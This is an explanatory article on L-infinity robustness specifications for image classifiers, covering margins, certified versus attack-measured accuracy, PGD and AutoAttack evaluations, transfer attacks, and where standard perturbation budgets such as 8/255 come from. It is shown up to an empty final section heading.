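# L-infinity robustness specifications for image classifiers and how the perturbation budget is chosen

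## What does an L-infinity robustness specification require?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An L-infinity robustness specification requires the classifier to keep giving the correct label for a picture when every pixel value may change by up to a fixed amount. This amount is the budget, written ε (epsilon) and sometimes called the radius. A common choice for small colour photographs is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale used in image files.

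The requirement responds to a weakness of neural networks: a network that labels nearly all unaltered test images correctly can mislabel copies with changes a person would hardly notice. Researchers call such copies adversarial examples. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which set up a public ranking of defences, put the literature on the subject at more than 3,000 papers. A cap on the change to each pixel value is among the most studied ways to limit what an adversary may do to an image. It turns the vague wish that small changes should not matter into a statement that is either true or false for a given network, image and budget.

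### Pixels, scores and the margin

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each image is therefore a vector x of d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A "pixel value" is one of these numbers, the value of one colour at one pixel. Image files store pixel values as 8-bit whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide them by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1 and x is a point in [0, 1]ᵈ.

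The network computes a score for every class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Write s(x, j) for the score of class j and y for the correct label. The margin is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival:

m(x) = s(x, y) − max s(x, j), with the maximum over all j ≠ y

The answer is correct while the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest other score, is positive. If a picture of a cat scores 4.1 for "cat" and 3.2 for "dog", the runner-up, the margin is 0.9. An alteration that lowers "cat" to 3.7 and raises "dog" to 3.9 makes the margin −0.2, and the answer becomes "dog". Robustness depends on how far the margin can fall under the permitted changes. A large margin on the unaltered image is not in itself evidence of robustness, since multiplying all scores by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any answer.

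### The ball and the formal statement

The L-infinity norm measures the size of a change by its largest single component: ‖x‖∞ = max |xᵢ| (Zhang and Evans, 2018, *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*). Under this norm, moving one pixel value by eight steps is the same size of change as moving all 3,072 of them by eight steps. The Euclidean norm would rate the second change about 55 times larger.

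All images within ε of x form the L-infinity ball around x. Despite the name it is a box, because each pixel value has its own interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε and can take any place in it whatever the others do. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use exactly this fact to write the ball as a short list of linear inequalities. They also keep only the part of the ball that consists of valid images. The specification then reads:

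for every x′ in [0, 1]ᵈ with max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, s(x′, y) > s(x′, j) for every class j ≠ y

Put differently, the smallest margin anywhere in the ball must be positive. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, express the same demand in the general vocabulary of software verification. For them a property pairs a set of inputs with a set of permitted outputs, and a specification is a collection of properties. L-infinity robustness supplies one property per labelled image: the inputs are the ball, and the permitted outputs are the score lists in which no class beats the correct one. (Their version lets a tie pass, which makes a difference only when two scores are exactly equal.)

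An image belongs to its own ball, so an image that the network already misclassifies fails at every budget, including zero. The ball for 4/255 lies inside the ball for 8/255, so an image that passes at the larger budget also passes at the smaller one. The share of images that pass therefore cannot rise as ε grows.

The specification also requires the network's answer to be correct, not just stable. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines a local robust radius as the distance to the nearest input on which the network's answer changes. A network that classifies an image of a cat and its close variants as a dog may have a large radius at that image, but it fails the specification because the formula uses the correct label y rather than the network's answer on the original image.

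### What "for every" demands

The ball contains infinitely many points, so nobody can check them one at a time. For a linear classifier there is a shortcut. Suppose there are two classes and the margin is w·x + b, with one weight per pixel value. The worst image in the ball moves every pixel value by the full budget against the sign of its weight, and its margin, leaving aside the limits at 0 and 1, is

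w·x + b − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

One calculation determines whether a linear classifier meets the specification at a given image. Small changes to many input values can add up to a large change in the margin. With 3,072 weights of average absolute value 0.01, a budget of 8/255 can reduce the margin by about 0.96.

A neural network is not linear, so the worst image is not necessarily at a corner we can identify in advance. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact answer is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, researchers approach the question in two ways.

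An attack searches the ball for a misclassified image. If it finds one, the specification is false for the original image. A failed search shows very little, since the search may have been poor, and Zhao does not count a single failed attack as evidence of robustness. A verifier tries to prove that the margin stays positive throughout the ball, which would establish the specification. Failure may only mean that the proof method was too crude, although Tjeng and colleagues distinguish "complete" verifiers, which reach a definite answer for every image if they have enough time, from "incomplete" ones, which can leave an image undecided however long they run.

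Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a named attack at a named budget. Because the attack may miss some adversarial examples, robust accuracy is an upper bound on the share of images that satisfy the specification. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves the specification, so it is a lower bound on that same share. Some papers use different terms. Croce and colleagues define "robust accuracy" as the true share, which their attacks bound from above, and Tjeng and colleagues call the true share "adversarial accuracy". The robust accuracy in a results table is nearly always the figure measured after an attack.

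A weaker attack gives a looser upper bound on robust accuracy. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that counts an image as broken if any one of them succeeds. In a comparison of 49 published results, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10% in 13 cases and 30% in 8. The networks were the same, but AutoAttack found counterexamples that the earlier searches had missed.

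De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, gives all three figures for pairs of networks with the same architecture. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 they are:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Certified accuracy (first 500 test images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On attacked images (adversarial training) | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| With a verifier's bounds (certified training) | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

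For the adversarially trained network, the true share could be anywhere from 0% to about 42%, while the other network's lower and upper bounds are nearly equal. The adversarially trained network is the better choice for classifying the most images correctly under known attacks, but only the other network provides a guarantee.

However, the bounds must refer to the same images. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, De Palma reports a robust accuracy of 32.30% and a certified accuracy of 32.6% for one network. The certified accuracy, which is the lower bound, can exceed the upper bound here because it again covers only the first 500 test images.

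A fourth measure, the attack success rate, is the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the network to misclassify. Robust accuracy therefore equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate. For the two CIFAR-10 networks in the table, the success rates are about 47% and 33%. The certified network has the lower success rate but also lower robust accuracy, because it classifies fewer clean images correctly, so an attack success rate can mislead when reported without clean accuracy.

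The bounds occasionally meet. Tjeng and colleagues tested a classifier for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.1. Their verifier found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest robust, so exactly 95.62% met the specification. They describe this as the first exact result of its kind for an MNIST classifier.

### How large the ball is

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a pixel value of 100 may become any of the 17 whole numbers from 92 to 108. Each of the image's 3,072 values can change independently, so an image with no value within 8 of 0 or 255 has 17³⁰⁷² different 8-bit images in its ball, roughly 1 followed by 3,780 zeros. Values closer to the ends of the scale have fewer options. For example, a value of 0 can rise to 8 but cannot fall.

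| Budget | As a decimal | Range for a pixel value of 100 | Whole values in that range | Euclidean distance to a corner (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.0039 | 99 to 101 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 2/255 | 0.0078 | 98 to 102 | 5 | 0.43 |
| 4/255 | 0.0157 | 96 to 104 | 9 | 0.87 |
| 8/255 | 0.0314 | 92 to 108 | 17 | 1.74 |
| 16/255 | 0.0627 | 84 to 116 | 33 | 3.48 |

The last column concerns the corners of the box, the images in which every pixel value has changed by the full budget. They lie at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from the centre. The separate RobustBench ranking for Euclidean changes on CIFAR-10 uses a budget of 0.5, and the corners of the 8/255 box are about three and a half times that far from the centre. Yet a Euclidean budget of 0.5 allows a single pixel value to change by 127 steps, while the box allows only 8. Neither set contains the other, so robustness in one does not imply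 robustness in the other.

The formula covers every real-valued point in the box, including points that no 8-bit image can represent. A proof for the whole box therefore covers every 8-bit image in it, but rounding a counterexample with fractional pixel values for storage may restore the correct answer. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) reports an extreme case, in networks that predict the next day's price movement from market data drawn as images. At a budget of 0.25/255, a quarter of one brightness step, an attack took one network from slightly better than chance to wrong on practically every image. These changes violate the specification, even though rounding would erase them in any 8-bit file. Whether the attack is a realistic threat depends on whether the adversary supplies files or can feed numbers directly into the network.

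### What must be fixed besides the number

An L-infinity specification needs more than a number such as ε = 0.03. It must also state the pixel scale, because a budget of 8 for values from 0 to 255 is 8/255 for values from 0 to 1. Rounding the budget causes a smaller discrepancy. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) avoids it by printing each budget both ways, with 0.031373 beside 8/255. Other papers use 0.031, which is about 7.9/255, and the RobustBench leaderboard flags an entry that did so. A budget of 0.03 is about 7.65/255. These differences of 1% to 4% seldom change a conclusion, but in 8-bit images both 0.031 and 0.03 allow a pixel value to change by at most 7 instead of 8.

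Normalisation can cause much larger discrepancies. Before pixel values reach many networks, a preliminary step subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ, both computed from training images. If σ is 0.25, a budget of 0.03 applied after the division is 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.0075 in pixel units, or just under 2/255. Two papers that both report "ε = 0.03" could therefore differ by a factor of four. If σ differs between the colours, a single budget applied after normalisation also gives red and blue different budgets in pixel units.

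The appendix to *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* gives a clean method, which is to define the budget ε on pixel values from 0 to 1 and convert it to ε/σ where the network needs normalised inputs. The limits of the valid range need the same conversion, to (0 − μ)/σ and (1 − μ)/σ. With a mean μ of 0.5 and a standard deviation σ of 0.25, a normalised image runs from −2 to 2, so an attack that clipped it to the range from 0 to 1 would search the wrong set of images.

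Clipping sets any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. Tjeng and colleagues build this valid range into their definition, whereas Boetius and colleagues and De Palma define the ball without it. The unclipped ball is larger, so the requirement is stricter, and a proof for it also covers the clipped ball. Omitting the range can therefore make certified accuracy too low but not too high. Attacks do need the range, because an input with a pixel value of 1.02 is not an image and so is not a valid counterexample.

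Clipping also shrinks changes. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) notes that random noise no longer uses its full budget after clipping. The L-infinity size stays at its nominal value if even one pixel value can still change by the full amount, but the Euclidean size falls with every value that hits a limit. For this reason, *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* reports the size of the changes after clipping alongside the nominal budgets.

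ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, and networks crop and rescale them differently before use. There is no agreed way to account for this when applying the perturbation budget. Croce and colleagues apply the same budget of 4/255 to whatever input the network receives after this preparation, because the limit applies to each pixel value separately and so does not depend on how many there are. They concede that the sets of images an attack can search are then not fully comparable between networks. An attack can change 150,528 pixel values in a 224 × 224 input, and more than five times as many in a 512 × 512 input.

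The order of preparation and perturbation matters most when preparation enlarges an image. In the market-data study, one kind of picture starts as a 15 × 15 grid of indicator values and is enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels by copying. An adversary who can alter only the original grid controls 225 numbers, while one who can alter the enlarged picture, as in that study, controls 65,536. Requiring robustness to changes in the enlarged picture is much stricter at the same ε, so the study describes its attacks as a stress test of the rendered images.

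A usable specification must give the pixel scale and valid range as well as the maximum change. For example, each pixel value of a 32 × 32 image, on a scale from 0 to 1 and before normalisation, may change by up to 8/255, and the result must stay between 0 and 1.

### What the specification leaves open

Each instance of the specification applies to one labelled image. Boetius and colleagues, who modify networks until they satisfy such specifications, used groups of 25 MNIST training images with a budget of 0.03. Each modified network was guaranteed robust only within the balls around its own 25 images, and they say that specifications this small have no practical relevance. Certified accuracy on a large test set is more informative, but it is a statistical estimate for future images and holds only to the extent that they come from the same source as the test set. A new image in use also has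 no known label, so a verifier can prove that the network's answer is the same throughout the ball, but not that it is correct.

Many harmless changes fall outside the ball. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by 200 steps, and brightening it evenly by 20 steps already exceeds a budget of 8/255. Zhang and Evans accept that such distances do not adequately measure how similar two images look, and note that small geometric changes can also produce adversarial examples. Croce and colleagues call robustness to changes that are small by these distances necessary but not sufficient.

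The specification also treats all mistakes alike. Mistaking one dog breed for another violates it just as mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign does. Zhang and Evans object to this for security uses, where only some confusions are worth an adversary's effort. They replace the single requirement with a table that scores the harm of mistaking each class for another.

Finally, the formula uses one label y for the entire ball. Croce and colleagues use budgets from the literature that researchers chose so that the true label should stay the same, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. At ε = 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey picture, so no classifier can meet the specification for two images with different labels. Even at much smaller ε, the specification makes sense only where the altered images still match the label.

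## How does attack success grow with the budget?

A larger budget never makes an attack harder, but success rises much faster against some networks than others. Attacks on a network trained only for clean accuracy succeed on nearly every image at a budget of 1/255. Against networks trained on attacked images, they succeed on roughly 30% to 50% of ImageNet photographs, even at 4/255.

### How small changes add up

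The worst-case perturbation in the ball shifts a linear score w·x by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For a CIFAR-10 image and 3,072 weights of size 0.01, ε = 8/255 gives the shift of about 0.96 calculated earlier.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel value rises or falls by 8/255, the changes are just as large, but most of their effects cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is ε × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The worst-case shift of 0.96 is √d ≈ 55 times as large. For random noise to typically have that much effect, its budget would have to be about 1.74, which exceeds the full pixel range of 0 to 1. A network can therefore tolerate heavy random noise and still fail under a much smaller change chosen by an attacker.

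If the weights all have the same fixed magnitude, the worst-case change in the score grows in proportion to d, the number of pixel values, while the change from a random perturbation grows in proportion to √d. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the ratio between them is about 388. The ratio is smaller when the weights are unequal, and it falls to 1 if the score depends on a single pixel value.

A neural network's margin is nearly linear over a small enough ball, so the gradient g, which lists how fast the margin changes with each pixel value, can take the place of w. The largest predicted drop in the margin is ε‖g‖₁, so an image with margin m should fail at a budget of about m/‖g‖₁. For a margin of 0.9 and the weights above, that is 0.029, or about 7.5/255. The ratio m/‖g‖₁ is a better guide to robustness than the margin alone because it stays the same when all scores are multiplied by ten.

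### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

The fast gradient sign method applies the linear argument directly. Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, write it as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

where J is the cross-entropy loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label y a lower probability. The attack computes one gradient and jumps straight to a corner of the box. For a linear classifier with two classes, no image in the ball is worse.

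For a neural network, some perturbation in the ball usually does more damage than a single gradient step. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much of the linearly predicted drop, ε‖g‖₁, an attack achieves. They took 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features, and trained a linear classifier on top of each. At 1/255, a single step on the median image achieved 92% of the predicted drop for DINO ViT-S/16, but only 8% for a ResNet-50 and 13% for a CLIP model. An attack of many small steps achieved 151%, 123% and 107%, respectively. The linear prediction was roughly the right size for all three, but for the ResNet-50 and the CLIP model, the gradient at the original image was a poor guide to the rest of the ball.

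Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by computing the gradient again after every small step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the ball. Because the ball is a box, the projection moves each pixel value outside its permitted interval to the nearer end of that interval. Dong and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.15ε, enough to travel 1.5 times the width of the box. PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball, and careful researchers repeat it from several, since a single run can get stuck where no small step raises the loss.

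The difference between one-step and many-step attacks is especially large for networks trained only on one-step attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained this way at 12/255 correctly classified 80.23% of clean images but 0.00% after AutoAttack at the same budget.

The first of AutoAttack's four attacks is a version of PGD that increases the cross-entropy loss and adapts its step size as it runs. The second works the same way but targets particular wrong classes, and its loss is built from differences between scores so that rescaling all the scores does not affect it. The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary, searches for the nearest misclassified image instead of the highest-loss image in a fixed ball. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack.

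Combining the four attacks can reduce accuracy much further than some of them do alone. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested a face classifier with a privacy defence called MID at a budget of 0.031. Accuracy was 95.0% on clean images, 88.8% under Square alone, 16.9% under Fast Adaptive Boundary alone, 0.9% under each of the two PGD variants alone, and 0% under all four combined.

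Even a long PGD run tends to give a higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack. One CIFAR-10 network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* scored 51.31% at 8/255 after 50 PGD steps but 42.43% after AutoAttack. The gap is usually smaller for the ImageNet networks from the RobustBench ranking in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). With 100 PGD steps at 4/255, it ranges from 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points across eleven of them, which is still enough to reverse the order of two networks.

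### The smallest failing radius

Each image has a smallest failing radius, the budget at which its ball first contains an image that the network misclassifies:

r(x) = min ‖δ‖∞ such that x + δ is a valid image with the wrong answer

An image that the network already gets wrong has a radius of 0. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define a network's robustness curve as the share of test images with r(x) > ε at each budget ε, which is the true robust accuracy at that budget. The attack success curve gives the same information in reverse. It is the share of correctly classified images with r(x) ≤ ε, which is the cumulative distribution of their radii.

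Suppose ten images have radii of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 1.1, 2.5 and 6, in units of 1/255. The network misclassifies the image with radius 0 even without an attack, so clean accuracy is 90%. At a budget of 0.5/255, the network withstands every attack on five of the ten images. Attacks can succeed on four of the nine it classified correctly, or 44%. At 1/255, they can succeed on six of the nine, or 67%. The curve rises steeply where many radii are close together and is flat over ranges that contain none.

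No attack always finds the misclassified image nearest to the original, so measured radii are upper bounds on the true radii. A measured success curve therefore lies on or below the true one.

The simplest way to draw the curve is to repeat an attack at several budgets. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and notes that many papers test only one value. Dong and colleagues instead ran a binary search for the smallest successful ε on each image. Scionis and colleagues used attacks that shrink the radius after a success and expand it after a failure, so one run gives a radius for each image and so the whole curve.

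The median radius, the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, is a convenient summary. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) prefers it because it requires no threshold chosen in advance. In that paper, images that the network already misclassifies count as 0 and failed attacks count as infinity. A single failed attack would make an average infinite, but the median stays finite as long as fewer than half the attacks fail.

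Radii also allow classifiers to be compared image by image. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) estimates them by bisection with AutoAttack for 388 clothing images that all its classifiers labelled correctly. These estimates show how often one classifier has a larger radius than another on the same image, which cannot be determined from their robust accuracies alone.

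### Where undefended networks fail

Huang and colleagues give an unusually detailed curve of attack success for budgets below one brightness step. They tested 42 encoders, none of them adversarially trained, on images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the median success rate across the encoders.

| Budget | PGD with 10 steps | PGD with 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 33.3% | 44.0% |
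| 0.375/255 | 51.3% | 66.1% |
| 0.5/255 | 66.7% | 82.2% |
| 0.75/255 | 84.9% | 95.3% |
| 1/255 | 93.9% | 98.7% |

In these figures, an attack counts as a success only when the class ranked second on the clean image overtakes the correct one. Another class may overtake it at a smaller budget, so the success rates counting any wrong class are at least this high.

For a typical undefended encoder, the median image fails between 0.25/255 and 0.375/255. Rounding to 8 bits would erase a change that small. The smallest budget at which the ball contains another 8-bit image is 1/255, and there the longer attack already succeeds on almost every image. At the budgets researchers normally use, the curve for an undefended network has levelled off. The two undefended face classifiers in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* had clean accuracies of 95.8% and 95.0%, and both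 fell to 0% under AutoAttack at 0.031, or about 8/255. A test at that budget cannot distinguish one undefended network from another, even when their radii differ several-fold.

### Where adversarially trained networks fail

Training on attacked images moves the whole curve to the right. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports clean and robust accuracy on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, from which the success rate follows. Five of its networks, under their RobustBench labels, cover the range:

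| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 (AutoAttack) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo 2022, Swin-B | 75.3% | 38.8% | 48% |
| Debenedetti 2022, XCiT-S12 | 74.5% | 43.1% | 42% |
| Chen 2024, Wide ResNet-50-2 | 69.6% | 42.4% | 39% |
| Rodriguez-Munoz 2024, Swin-B | 79.1% | 53.1% | 33% |
| Singh 2023, ConvNeXt-S | 75.0% | 53.6% | 29% |

All five have a median radius above 4/255 on the images they classify correctly, more than ten times the figure for the undefended encoders. The comparison is rough because full ImageNet has ten times as many classes as ImageNet-100.

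On CIFAR-10, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on twenty defended networks at 8/255, again with 1,000 images. Of the twelve trained against L-infinity changes, eleven had robust accuracy between 51.0% and 67.8%, and one had 0.0%. The four trained against Euclidean changes had between 29.6% and 44.1%, and two trained against changes to a small number of pixels had 0%. So a network with long radii in one norm can have very short radii in another.

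Comparing networks at a single budget can also be misleading. At 8/255, a network by Gowal and colleagues came third in this set with 66.5%, behind two with 67.8%. It came first by a clear margin when measured by the area under the curve, so its accuracy must be higher than theirs at some other budgets. On ImageNet, Scionis and colleagues show two networks whose curves cross beyond 4/255. One leads by 8.7 points at the standard budget but falls behind at larger ones. When they ranked ten ImageNet networks at a range of budgets, every network moved by at least two places. They propose ranking by area instead, which avoids choosing one ε but gives weight to budgets that may be irrelevant to a given use. They recommend that practitioners also look at the part of the curve that matters to them.

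### Budget and attack effort

The perturbation budget determines which images an attack may use. Attack effort, meaning the number of steps, restarts and different methods, determines how thoroughly the attack searches those images. Raising either one increases measured success, but only the budget changes the specification. Dong and colleagues draw separate curves for each. Huang and colleagues instead use "budget" to mean the number of steps.

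In their measurements at a fixed ε of 0.375/255, going from 10 to 100 PGD steps lowered the share of surviving images by 27.7 percentage points for the ViT-B/16 encoder and by 27.0 and 25.7 points for two versions of Swin, but by only 1.7 points for DINO ViT-B/16. A ranking based on 10 steps therefore favours networks for which 10 steps are too few.

In the first table above, the median success rate is 66.1% with 100 steps at a budget of 0.375/255, and 66.7% with 10 steps at 0.5/255. For these encoders, ten times as many steps had about the same effect as a budget one third larger. Before comparing results from two papers with slightly different budgets, it helps to check whether their attacks used a similar number of steps.

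Survival can keep falling after 100 steps. In the main experiment of Huang and colleagues, which used Euclidean changes, survival for ViT-B/16 fell from about 60% after 10 steps to 8% after 200 and 6% after 500. Going from 10 to 200 steps raised the computing time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours. Survival after 10 steps had essentially no rank correlation with the later drop in survival (−0.006). A better predictor was the extra margin that 10 steps removed compared with one step, relative to the linear prediction. Its correlation with the later drop was 0.811 in the Euclidean test and 0.819 in the L-infinity test with 100 steps.

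Adversarially trained networks seem much less sensitive to extra attack effort beyond AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues built combinations of attacks that make up to 12,000 passes through the network per image, compared with at most about 6,700 for AutoAttack in their L-infinity tests. On 13 networks not used to design the combinations, AutoAttack's robust accuracies at the standard perturbation budgets were lower by only 0.2 points on average. This agreement is reassuring, but both methods rely heavily on gradients and could miss the same counterexamples, which only a verifier can rule out.

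### Signs of a failing attack

True attack success cannot fall as ε grows, because each ball contains all the smaller ones. If a measured curve falls, the search got worse in the larger ball. This happens easily with the fast gradient sign method, which tests only one corner of the ball and can miss a misclassified image between the original and that corner. For this reason, Dong and colleagues step through values of ε before starting their binary search. A researcher can also remove the dip by keeping every counterexample found at smaller budgets, but the dip still suggests a problem with the attack.

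The curve is also constrained at large budgets. At ε = 0.5, all balls contain the same grey image, and the network can give that image only one label. The CIFAR-10 test set has equally many images of each of its ten classes, so true robust accuracy at that budget is at most 10%. At ε = 1, the ball contains every valid image, so true success is 100% for any network that ever changes its answer. An attack that leaves 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5 has missed counterexamples that exist, so its results at 8/255 deserve little trust.

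A common cause is a masked gradient, which does not point towards counterexamples even though they are nearby. The gradient may be almost zero, or it may change direction so quickly that a step along it achieves nothing. Some defences mask the gradient, deliberately or by accident, through rounding, random transformations or extreme scores. An attack that does not use gradients can check for this. SPSA, for example, adds a tiny random pattern to the image, separately subtracts it, and estimates a slope from the difference in the loss. Dong and colleagues average 100 such estimates for each step. An attack that uses the true gradient should find at least as many counterexamples as SPSA, so if SPSA finds more, the gradient is misleading.

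Yadav and colleagues found this in one family of classifiers, which pass the image through thousands of fixed random waves and learn only a linear score on top. When the wave frequencies came from a distribution with many extreme values, accuracy under gradient attacks stayed high even at very large budgets, but SPSA reduced it substantially. When the frequencies came from a Gaussian distribution, gradient attacks were stronger than SPSA and the problem did not appear.

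Accuracy can also decline slowly without any error in the evaluation. The same paper reports that a kernel classifier, which scores an image by its similarity to training images, kept 73.4% accuracy on handwritten Japanese characters at 40/255, while a small neural network with adversarial training kept 28.0%. SPSA did not reveal masking. The characters are high-contrast drawings, so large budgets may leave their shapes intact. But Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the main attacks were developed for neural networks and may overestimate the robustness of other classifiers.

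Checking that accuracy falls as the budget grows rules out some bad attacks, but an attack that does not account for the defence can easily pass this check and still give far too optimistic a result. In *DRIFT* (2025), a defence that filters images before classification, accuracy under PGD fell steadily from 74.66% at 4/255 to 68.25% at 8/255, 62.96% at 16/255 and 58.62% at 20/255. The attacker in this test did not know about the filters, so the attack computed its gradients for a different system from the one it had to fool. The paper calls these figures an upper bound and separately reports attacks that take the defence into account.

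### Attacks carried over from another network

An attacker who cannot see the target network's gradients can train or download a substitute network, attack it, and give the resulting images to the target. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MAPE*, point out that these transfer attacks are hard to detect because they need no trial queries to the target. They generally need a larger budget than direct attacks, which follows from the linear argument.

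The substitute's gradient tells the attacker which way to move each pixel value. Where the target's gradient has the same sign, the change helps; where it has the opposite sign, it hurts. Let p be the share of ‖g‖₁, the target's total sensitivity, that belongs to pixel values on which the two networks agree. The target's margin then falls by

ε‖g‖₁(2p − 1)

instead of ε‖g‖₁. With p = 0.5 the attack does no better on average than random noise. With p = 0.6 it achieves one fifth of the worst case, so it needs five times the budget for the same effect. In the earlier example with 3,072 equal weights, the shift at 8/255 would be 0.19 instead of 0.96. That is still 11 times the standard deviation of random noise, so even a modest agreement between networks is useful to an attacker.

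The factor of five is only an illustration, because real networks are not linear and their agreement varies along the way, but it fits the observed pattern. With that factor, an undefended target with a radius of 0.5/255 would fail at 2.5/255, well within the usual budgets, while a robust one with a radius of 4/255 would fail only at 20/255. In *RobustBlack* (2024), transfer attacks from undefended substitutes succeeded on 7% to 90% of images against an undefended ResNet-50, depending on the method. Black-box attacks against a robustly trained ResNet-50 succeeded on about 1% to 4%.

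Success rates on the undefended target vary widely because some methods depend less than others on the peculiarities of their substitute. Liu and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this dependence, including randomly resizing the image before computing each gradient, carrying momentum from one step to the next and combining the gradients of several networks. All of these are meant to raise p in the formula. Researchers also use larger budgets. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses 16/255 for its transfer tests, and *RobustBlack* includes tests at 8/255 and 16/255.

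A low success rate for transfer attacks is weak evidence that a network meets the specification. In *RobustBlack*, no black-box attack succeeded more than 4.1% of the time against one robust ResNet-18, but AutoAttack, which had full access to the network, succeeded 50.5% of the time.

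## Where do the standard budgets come from?

The two best-known budgets, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, became standard through a 2017 paper that gives no reason for either number. Several other budgets have a stated reason, such as the precision of image files or whether a person would notice the change. Much of the agreement since then comes from researchers reusing a number to compare results.

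### From a distance to a limit

The first work on adversarial examples in neural networks had no budget. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the nearest image to which a network would give a chosen wrong label. They measured nearness by Euclidean distance, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂ such that x′ is in [0, 1]ᵈ and the network gives it the chosen label

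Solving this problem gives the size of the change, so nobody has to choose it in advance. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, reports that the smallest average distortion in these experiments was 0.062. That number measures how fragile certain networks were and does not limit how much an adversary may change an image.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method and argued for limiting the change to each pixel value. The method needs ε as an input, which made a budget necessary.

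### One step of an 8-bit image

An 8-bit image file discards brightness differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier has no good reason to react to differences that the camera or the file cannot record. If every pixel value changes by less than the data's precision, the label should stay the same, at least where the classes are well separated. This condition applies to each pixel value separately, which leads naturally to the L-infinity norm. Goodfellow and colleagues combined it with the argument that many small changes add up in a linear model.

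Two brightness levels less than one step apart can round to neighbouring whole numbers, so a classifier should tolerate a difference of one step between stored values. This argument supports a budget of about 1/255, but not one of 8/255.

The paper's best-known picture, which follows the argument closely, shows a panda that GoogLeNet no longer recognises after a change of ε = 0.007. According to the caption, this is the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that bit is 1/255. Reading 0.007 as a value on that scale would give 1.8 steps of 1/255, nearly twice the actual change.

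For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25, about 64 times the smallest difference the image file can store, and justified it differently. MNIST pixels are nearly all "ink" or "no ink", so they expected a classifier to handle changes within a range of width 0.5 (±0.25). They add that people can read the perturbed images without difficulty, but report no test of this.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used a budget of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 without giving a reason. The images had been preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the budget is not 0.1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. If the preprocessing only rescaled pixel values that had a standard deviation of 0.25, the budget would be 0.05 in pixel units, or about 13/255.

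### Sixteen steps on ImageNet

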